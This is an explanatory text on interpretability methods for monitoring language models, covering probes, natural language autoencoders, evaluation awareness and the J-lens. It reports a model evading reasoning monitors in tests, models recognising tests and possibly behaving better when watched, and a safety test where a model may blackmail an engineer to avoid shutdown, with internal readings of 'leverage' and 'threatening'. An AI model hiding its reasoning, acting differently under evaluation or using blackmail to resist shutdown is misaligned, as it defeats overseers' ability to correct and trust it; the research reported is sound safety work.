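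OpenAI says that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, however, some of the improvement could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour.

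Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This lets a model do more computation between one written word and the next. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design. Several experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Davies and Bearman also report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

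OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. One alternative it is investigating is monitoring a model's activations directly.

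## Can a language model's internal states be put into words?

To monitor a model's activations, a company has to find out what the numbers mean. The simplest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. Probes work like the decoders that researchers fit to brain recordings.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations differ for true and false statements. They give the model many statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and save an activation for each. They train the probe on these activations and the labels "true" and "false", without showing it the statements. For an activation *h*, a simple probe calculates

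*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

If the probe does well, the activations contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned something other than truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that true statements also tend to be reasonable ones, or ones that experts widely believe, and a probe trained on ordinary examples could be detecting any of these. Researchers can test for this with statements that are widely believed but false.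 To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations and see what the model does.

### Editing a board the model never saw

The best-known example of such a change involves the board game Othello. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello games. In new games, its moves were almost always legal, although it was never given the board or the rules. The researchers could use probes to read what was on each square from the model's activations.

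Li's team then chose a square and altered the activations until the probe classified the disc there as the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves now mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for arrangements that no real game could produce. The model's input, the list of moves played so far, had not changed, so the altered activations must have caused the new predictions. If the probe had found information that the model never used, editing it would not have changed the predictions to match the altered board.

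Simple probes did badly at detecting whether a square was black or white, so Li's team used more complicated ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves. Friedman and Duede treat the episode as a warning that researchers can project their own concepts onto a model. The episode also means that when a probe fails, the model may still have the information in a form the researchers didn't think of.

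### Is there a direction for truth?

A simple probe's weights *w* define a direction, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that classifiers could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but gets "Paris is not in Italy" wrong isn't detecting truth in general.

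Later researchers repaired much of this. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models do have a clear direction for truth. Their probes worked on kinds of statement they hadn't been trained on, and pushing activations along the direction made the model treat false statements as true, and the reverse. Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the earlier failures by proposing that there are two directions. In their account, a statement's activation is roughly

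*h* = *m* + *τg* + *τnp*

where *m* is an average activation, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* represents truth in general, while *p* reverses when the statement contains a "not".

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns weights that point along *g* + *p*, because that is where true and false affirmatives differ. A true negated statement lies along *g* − *p* from the average, so its score is

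(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|²

If *g* and *p* are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *p* is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements false. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements lets it isolate *g*.

A probe that reliably detects truth might still not detect belief. Friedman and Duede use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose, as a barrister may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence. Both guide what people say and do, but acceptance changes with the stakes, whereas belief should change with the evidence. They think that probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, and that researchers have to observe how a model behaves across many situations. Researchers could try to train a probe on examples that vary the stakes and the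 evidence separately, but Friedman and Duede say that working out how to build such a dataset would be a research project in itself.

### From concepts to sentences

Probes can find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of directions without any labels. Researchers believe that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*s are directions from the dictionary and nearly all the *a*s are zero. Training rewards it for reproducing the activation accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate a direction most strongly and gives the direction a label, such as "Texas". Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural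 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can predict when a direction is active and still describe only something that usually accompanies what the direction represents. The result is also a list of concepts, so it has the problem Chalmers raised, that we can find *kill* and *humans* without knowing how they fit together.

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences, whereas the J-lens, a method in the next chapter, lists single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each autoencoder from two language models adapted from the model they are studying. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor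 tries to reproduce the activation, which is a list of numbers, from the description alone.

If *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction, the error is

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. To judge a whole set of reconstructions, the researchers calculate the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

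For example, if always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer wrote garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers began with supervised training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read pieces of text and write down what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stopped. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

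The next stage uses reinforcement learning and no longer requires the summaries. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the original activations more accurately from these descriptions. Training also makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to small reconstruction errors. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned at the start.

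The two models could still have developed a private code in ordinary-looking English. The researchers checked by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the conversation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though accuracy on one test rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

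### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

In the clearest demonstration, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and recorded its activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The description of that activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

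The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations. Subtracting the original's activation from the edited one's gives a list of numbers that should represent the change from rabbit to mouse. The researchers used this list to steer the model at the line break, with a strength proportional to the size of the real activation.

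Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. Replacement did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located its planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore lie partly in other layers or at other positions.

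The experiment shows that something in the description affected the poem. The position matters because the model had the rhyme in its activations several words before writing it. But adding numbers that represent "mouse" might make any model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had planned to write about a rabbit. The researchers acknowledge this and describe another experiment, covered in a later chapter, in which the edited word doesn't appear in the answer.

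The descriptions can also suggest where to look for evidence that researchers can check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. They suspected that the training data contained foreign-language messages that someone had translated into English without translating the answers, and found data that matched.

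### Does the model think it is being tested?

Companies test a model's behaviour before releasing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but it could also have evaluation awareness without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. They instead picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A second language model graded the 50 descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found signs of it in at least one. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on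 97 per cent.

Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers couldn't check these results directly. Instead, they made three changes that should affect how strongly the model suspected it was being tested, and looked at whether the measurements moved in the expected direction.

Measured awareness of being tested was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the tool flagged two of 50 sessions (4 per cent) in which people used Claude for coding. The figures in Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), are 26 per cent for a well-known coding benchmark, 16 per cent for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

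**Steering.** The researchers compared activations for a prompt that told the model it was being tested with those for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised measured test awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered that measure.

Researchers asked Claude to rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

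The tool flagged two of 50 coding transcripts, which gives a rough false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. The evaluations that barely passed 5 per cent are therefore weak evidence on their own, but the pattern across all three manipulations is much harder to attribute to chance.

It is less clear that the tool detected a belief. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. Steering is harder to explain this way, because the researchers built the steering direction from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing. But this shows only that the verbalizer can detect the idea of a test once someone has added it. The two coding sessions that the tool flagged were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the idea of a test was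 present even though the model had no reason to think it was being tested.

### The blackmail test

In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the tool's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

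Across many runs of this test, the tool found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Sampling explains part of the gap, because the responses were thousands of tokens long and the model usually mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of them. If it did so in 100 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss the passage about 36 per cent of the time. But sampling can't explain all of it, because the researchers also checked tokens right next to the written suspicion, and even the descriptions of those contained no sign of it. A description without any sign of awareness is therefore poor evidence that the model suspects nothing.

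The percentages also depend on an arbitrary choice about how many tokens to check. Suppose the grader flags each description independently with probability *q*. The share of transcripts it flags is then

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>50</sup>

A *q* of only about 0.6 per cent is enough to give a result of 26 per cent. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the result to 45 per cent without any change in the model. The researchers therefore say that the measure isn't calibrated, and that a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. They recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions.

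They could also have asked the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test, but they point out that it might lie, or might work out the answer from the whole transcript only when asked. The verbalizer sees a single activation, so it has less to work from, but it is also a language model and can make guesses.

### How often are the descriptions wrong?

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. In the rhyme experiment, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

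Statements about the general subject are right more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a report from a research training programme, gives Anthropic's accuracy figures for Opus 4.6 as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named people and things, and 24 per cent for details. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning, even as the reconstructions improved.

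Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes. They give more weight to a statement that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because they found such statements more likely to be true. They compare factual statements with the original text and try to confirm important findings by other methods. They also tried deleting one statement at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which statements in a given description were true.

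All of these checks concern statements about the text. If the verbalizer writes that a passage mentions a white jacket, anyone can check the passage. There is no comparable way to check a statement that the model is planning to deceive someone, and nobody knows whether such statements are wrong more or less often than statements about the text.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a blog post about a single open model, suggests why false details survive training. About 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations in that verbalizer's descriptions had no support in the text, yet swapping them for others of the same type harmed reconstruction about three times as much as rewriting the general topics did. A false detail can carry information about the text. For example, if the text says Mike is alive and the verbalizer writes that James is alive, the description still indicates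 that the text contained a man's name.

The same post reports a possible remedy, which is to reward the verbalizer for names and numbers that really appeared in the text. This raised the share of names and numbers that did from 12 to 42 per cent without reducing reconstruction quality. Since the verbalizer sees only the activation, at least some of the correct details must already have been recoverable from it. But the reward works only for statements that a program can compare with the text, so it can't directly correct false statements about what the model intends.

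### What does a good reconstruction show?

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the tool depends on the summaries used at the start of training. The researchers trained two versions using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the first in the normal way and the second on summaries that they had asked Claude to write using only false statements. After reinforcement learning, the normal version explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, but 99.3 per cent of the second version's statements were implausible descriptions of the text. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal version's statements were plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

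One explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even when Claude wrote false summaries, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing the final paragraph, which usually describes the latest token, damages reconstruction far more than removing the two general paragraphs before it. The fraction of variance explained may therefore be a poor measure of the paragraphs that interest readers most.

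These figures come from a small model and a small amount of training data. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 gave accurate descriptions far more often, although it explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than the small model's version did. That is encouraging about Anthropic's tool, but it gives less reason to trust the variance explained as a measure of how accurate the descriptions are.

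In another version of the experiment, the researchers ended every starting summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same in every description takes up space without helping to identify any activation. So training removes some kinds of nonsense, but it may not remove a false statement that varies with the text.

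*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) draws a similar distinction between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The experiment used the reconstructor to turn several descriptions into activations, then chose the description whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation. When the alternatives came from other conversations, this method chose the right description in all 320 comparisons. When an alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it chose the original only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is compatible with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

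The test depends on the original description being true. Since verbalizers get many details wrong, some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions, which would push the result towards 50 per cent regardless of the judge's ability. The test also covers only one released tool and only claims about the text. Even so, the reconstructor has an advantage over any human monitor, because it can compare each description with the real activation.

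Šekrst and Geld explain why the reconstruction score can't settle whether the verbalizer's description is true. Suppose the verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The statement about deciding could then be false or missing without worsening the score. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a lineup, but who may still be wrong about what the suspect did.

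They contrast this with an earlier experiment at Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found signs that it worked out "Texas" before answering "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been the wrong label for that representation, the replacement would probably not have produced the capital of California.

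Another objection is that the verbalizer might just rewrite the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes a test that makes it less likely. Researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers built for the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. They couldn't have copied it from the trained models' answers, though they might have guessed it from the hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had similar success by describing the difference between a secretive model's activations and the original's. They also found that a tool can often be reused on a lightly modified model without retraining, which would make checking new versions more practical.

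Other researchers want to make the output easier to check. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes first turning an activation into text that people can inspect, then using that text to answer questions about the activation. Šekrst and Geld would separate the words that identify an activation from the words that describe what it does, and mark the descriptions as hypotheses until someone has tested them.

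They suggest testing these hypotheses with the method from the rhyme experiment. In the blackmail test, for example, researchers could change "this feels like a constructed scenario" to "this feels like a real emergency", turn both versions into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activations. If the edit barely changed the reconstruction, the reconstruction score was never evidence for the original phrase. If the edit did change the reconstruction and the model then blackmailed Kyle more often, that would be evidence that something close to the original phrase had made blackmail less likely. Researchers would still need other tests to tell whether the model had a belief about its situation or was only reacting to how the scenario was written.

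## Can a language model control what it thinks?

People can often think about one thing while doing another, such as working out how many weeks late a project is while copying figures into slides. To test whether a language model can do the same, researchers have to tell it to think about something while it writes unrelated text, then examine its activations, because the text won't show whether it complied.

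Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. They used a new method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later.

### How the J-lens works

Suppose researchers slightly raise one number in the activation at one layer and position. The change passes through the remaining layers, including at later positions that draw on this one, and alters the activations in the last layer. If raising the number by 0.01 raises some number in the last layer by 0.02, the effect is 2. A Jacobian is the table of all such effects. If a model's activations each contain 8,000 numbers, the table has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns.

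In any one text, this table mixes what an activation generally does with what it happens to do there. A representation of France might make "Paris" more likely after a question about capitals and "euro" more likely after a question about money. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the tables over a thousand passages, and over every position *t* paired with itself and each later position *t*′:

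*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

This gives one table for each layer ℓ. To read an activation *h* from that layer, they multiply it by the table, which gives a rough estimate of its effect on the last layer. They then treat the result as the model treats its real last-layer activations:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*))

Here norm rescales the list, *W* is the table the model itself uses to score every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the reading.

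An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. It works nearly as well in later layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the steps towards it.

The J-lens also gives every token a direction *v* at each layer, along which an activation favours that token. The J-space consists of all the activations that researchers can build from a few of these directions:

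*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ

None of the *a*s may be negative, and *k* is usually at most 25. Without a limit on *k*, nearly any activation would fit the definition, because there are more token directions than numbers in an activation. The J-space part of a real activation is the nearest such combination, and it never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. The readings start to make sense about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token.

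### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers, and "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence both times and wrote nothing about fruit or arithmetic.

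Over many trials, the target often ranked first in the reading when the researchers told the model to think about it, and almost never when the prompt didn't mention it. When they told the model to ignore it, the target ranked first at a rate between these two. This resembles the trouble that students in Wegner's experiment had in not thinking of a white bear.

A follow-up makes the fruit result look less like control. Mentioning the target in the prompt without any instruction put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model "Do not think about X" had about the same effect as mentioning X. A person who reads the words "citrus fruits" may also think of an orange without trying to. There is better evidence of control in the model representing the target much less when the prompt mentioned it but described it as irrelevant to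 the task.

The most convincing experiments never name the target. In one, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. The word "adjective" appeared in the readings when the model was asked what part of speech would come next, but not when it was asked for the next word, even though it answered with an adjective. In another, the model read text with lines of a fixed width. It could continue the text and break the line in the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. Numbers appeared when it was asked how many characters were in a line, and they appeared at even more positions when it was asked what letter that number starts with, although it never had to write a number. The text was identical, so the question must have changed what the model represented while reading it.

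Instructions had much less effect outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, another programming language. "Python" rose sharply in the readings, but a probe for Python code with its J-space part removed hardly responded. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code. So the model could represent the idea of Python on request without starting to process the code as Python. Similarly, people can imagine on request that it is raining, but they can't start believing it on request.

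The model could hold two topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, about as easily as one. A topic and a sum interfered with each other more, and rarely appeared at the same token. The answer to the sum came near the top of the readings in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model had only the sum to do.

When the researchers told the model not to think about something such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the topic nearly always appeared anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for a version without the later stages of training. It never appeared when the instruction was to think about the topic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction itself might have produced the word, whether or not the suppression failed, so the word does not show that the model noticed its own failure.

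A model may need to represent something to avoid it. In one prompt, a sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Across 63 prompts of this kind, removing the implied concept from the earlier J-space layers made the model roughly five times as likely to give the forbidden answer. The removal barely affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked.

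### Is the J-space doing the work?

Since the J-space part of an activation is so small, the words in it might be a by-product of processing elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They represented each item by a list of numbers, made the same way as the one for bread in Anthropic's introspection experiments. They split each list into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest.

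The researchers then swapped the item the model had chosen for another by changing either the J-space part or the rest, keeping the changes equally large. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant J-space content fixed.

Reaching the top five is an easier test than changing the answer. The comparison also favours the J-space, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. Silent reasoning is a harder test, since the relevant word may appear in neither the question nor the answer.

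For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped how far the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and changed nothing else, the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

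Swapping the direction for "spider" worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction itself partly encodes "8" and that swapping it changed the answer directly.

The researchers also represented the hidden step without the J-lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same thing. They again split this representation into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the one matching the new step in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, but only 6 per cent when they held the J-space content fixed. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to have passed through the J-space.

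Some reasoning doesn't fit this pattern. Swapping one country for another redirected the model's answers to questions about capitals, languages and so on in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never worked at the normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the directions for number words don't capture.

The model doesn't need the J-space for much of what it does. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, over a wide band of layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice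 questions, but it got almost no two-step questions right. Its accuracy on maths problems fell less if it wrote out its working. This supports the idea that a chain of thought can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

### Training a model to reflect

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through thousands of tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the reflections without the principles, but didn't train it on how to continue the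 tasks.

They went on to test the model without ever asking it to reflect. A language model graded its answers from 0 for openly honest to 1 for actively deceptive:

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related J-lens directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting progress after an agent has planted a fake software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

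After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space during these tests. On the first test, removing such words undid almost all of the improvement but made no difference to the original model. On the second, removing them also made the original model more deceptive, raising its score to 0.48, so that result is harder to interpret.

This is good evidence that what a model would say if asked to reflect affects its behavior even when nobody asks. It is weaker evidence that the model controls its own thoughts, because the researchers chose the principles and did the training. In Hieronymi's terms, they exercised managerial control over the model. Ruth could do something similar to herself by asking a friend to question her about her honesty every evening, but she would have decided to do that herself.

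### Is the J-space like a human workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. We can then talk about it, reason with it and use it in unfamiliar tasks.

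Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the modern version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but they also describe several differences between Claude and the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache write that human brain activity shows "ignition", meaning that a faint image either sets off strong, widespread activity or quickly fades, with little in between. After reading their first draft, Anthropic's team tested a language model on inputs that blended two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The early layers reflected the mixture, but from about a third of the way through, the activations mostly settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and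 Naccache accept this as a step towards ignition.

About 25 directions in the J-space are usually active at once, whereas people can keep only three or four things in mind. But many of the 25 turned out to be related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

A more basic difference is that Claude lacks recurrence. In the brain, signals cycle through the same circuits, so a person can keep a thought going without saying anything. Claude can draw on stored activations and on what it has written, but it has only a fixed series of layers for each token, so it can't keep thinking indefinitely before producing the next one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the succession of layers may partly make up for the lack of recurrence.

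Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, contributed another response to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They think the evidence is strong that Claude can report and reason with some of its representations much more easily than others, but they are less sure that these representations form a single system. The J-lens selects directions that strongly influence later words, so it could group representations that have little else in common and that affect the rest of the network in different ways. Neel Nanda, whose work on Othello appeared in the last chapter, also contributed a commentary. He reproduced some of the findings in a model with public weights.

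A more practical weakness of the J-lens is that it can list only single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in material a model reads, shows up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built a version that handles longer words and phrases, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and this version sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

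Even a complete list of words wouldn't show how they fit together. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what the model represents about spiders. The same limit applies to the test of instructed thought, where the word "orange" might be part of imagining an orange or just a sign that the model could easily say the word.

### Does the model perform a mental action?

Claude's silent arithmetic looks much like a person's, but most accounts of mental action require an intention, or at least an attempt. People don't generally think a calculator is trying to do anything when it works out 3² − 2, so doing the arithmetic isn't enough to show that Claude is trying to do it.

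Wu's account, on which acting depends on an intention doing the selecting, is the easiest to apply. When Claude reads the same passage after different questions, something selects what Claude represents and how it uses that content. If an intention to answer the question does the selecting, Claude performs a mental action, even though the individual words come up automatically. If the question drives the selection without any intention, Claude is no more active than a person who reads "citrus fruits" and thinks of oranges. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that puts content into the J-space, so their experiments don't show whether an intention does the selecting.

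Strawson would look for the action in setting the mind to a topic, not in the thoughts that follow. In these experiments the researchers chose the topic, so the model could have acted only by taking it up. For a person, following such an instruction would count as acting, since Ruth acts when she turns her mind to a sum that a colleague has set her.

Antonia Peacocke's emphasis on guidance suggests a further experiment. Researchers could delete "orange" from the J-space while the model copies the sentence and see whether the word returns at later tokens. If it returned only because the model attended to the instruction again, that would resemble being reminded. If the model also dropped unsuitable words, such as "carrot", and replaced them with other citrus fruits, that would look more like what the player does when she keeps going until she finds an adjective.

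Whether the model has the required intention depends partly on what intentions are. An interpretationist could attribute one if this best explained the model's behaviour across many situations, and the model's ability to follow new instructions while doing something else supports doing so. A representationalist would look for an internal state that represents the task and causes the model to carry it out. The words "thinking" and "imagery" in the readings might belong to such a state, but they could equally just reflect the wording of the instruction. Bratman's kind of intention must also persist and resist reconsideration, which copying one short sentence hardly tests.

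These answers don't depend on whether the model experiences anything when it does a sum. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences, and it is unclear whether any experiment could. Suppressing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. But it had the same effect when Claude described an imaginary person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, so the change may only reflect how the model writes about experience in general.

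## When does an internal reading reveal an intention?

In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned of the affair and of its own planned shutdown from a company's emails. As it read about the affair, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "scandal". By the time it was due to reply, the list included "threatening", "murder" and "solution". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the test, though anyone who saw only these words would expect it to.

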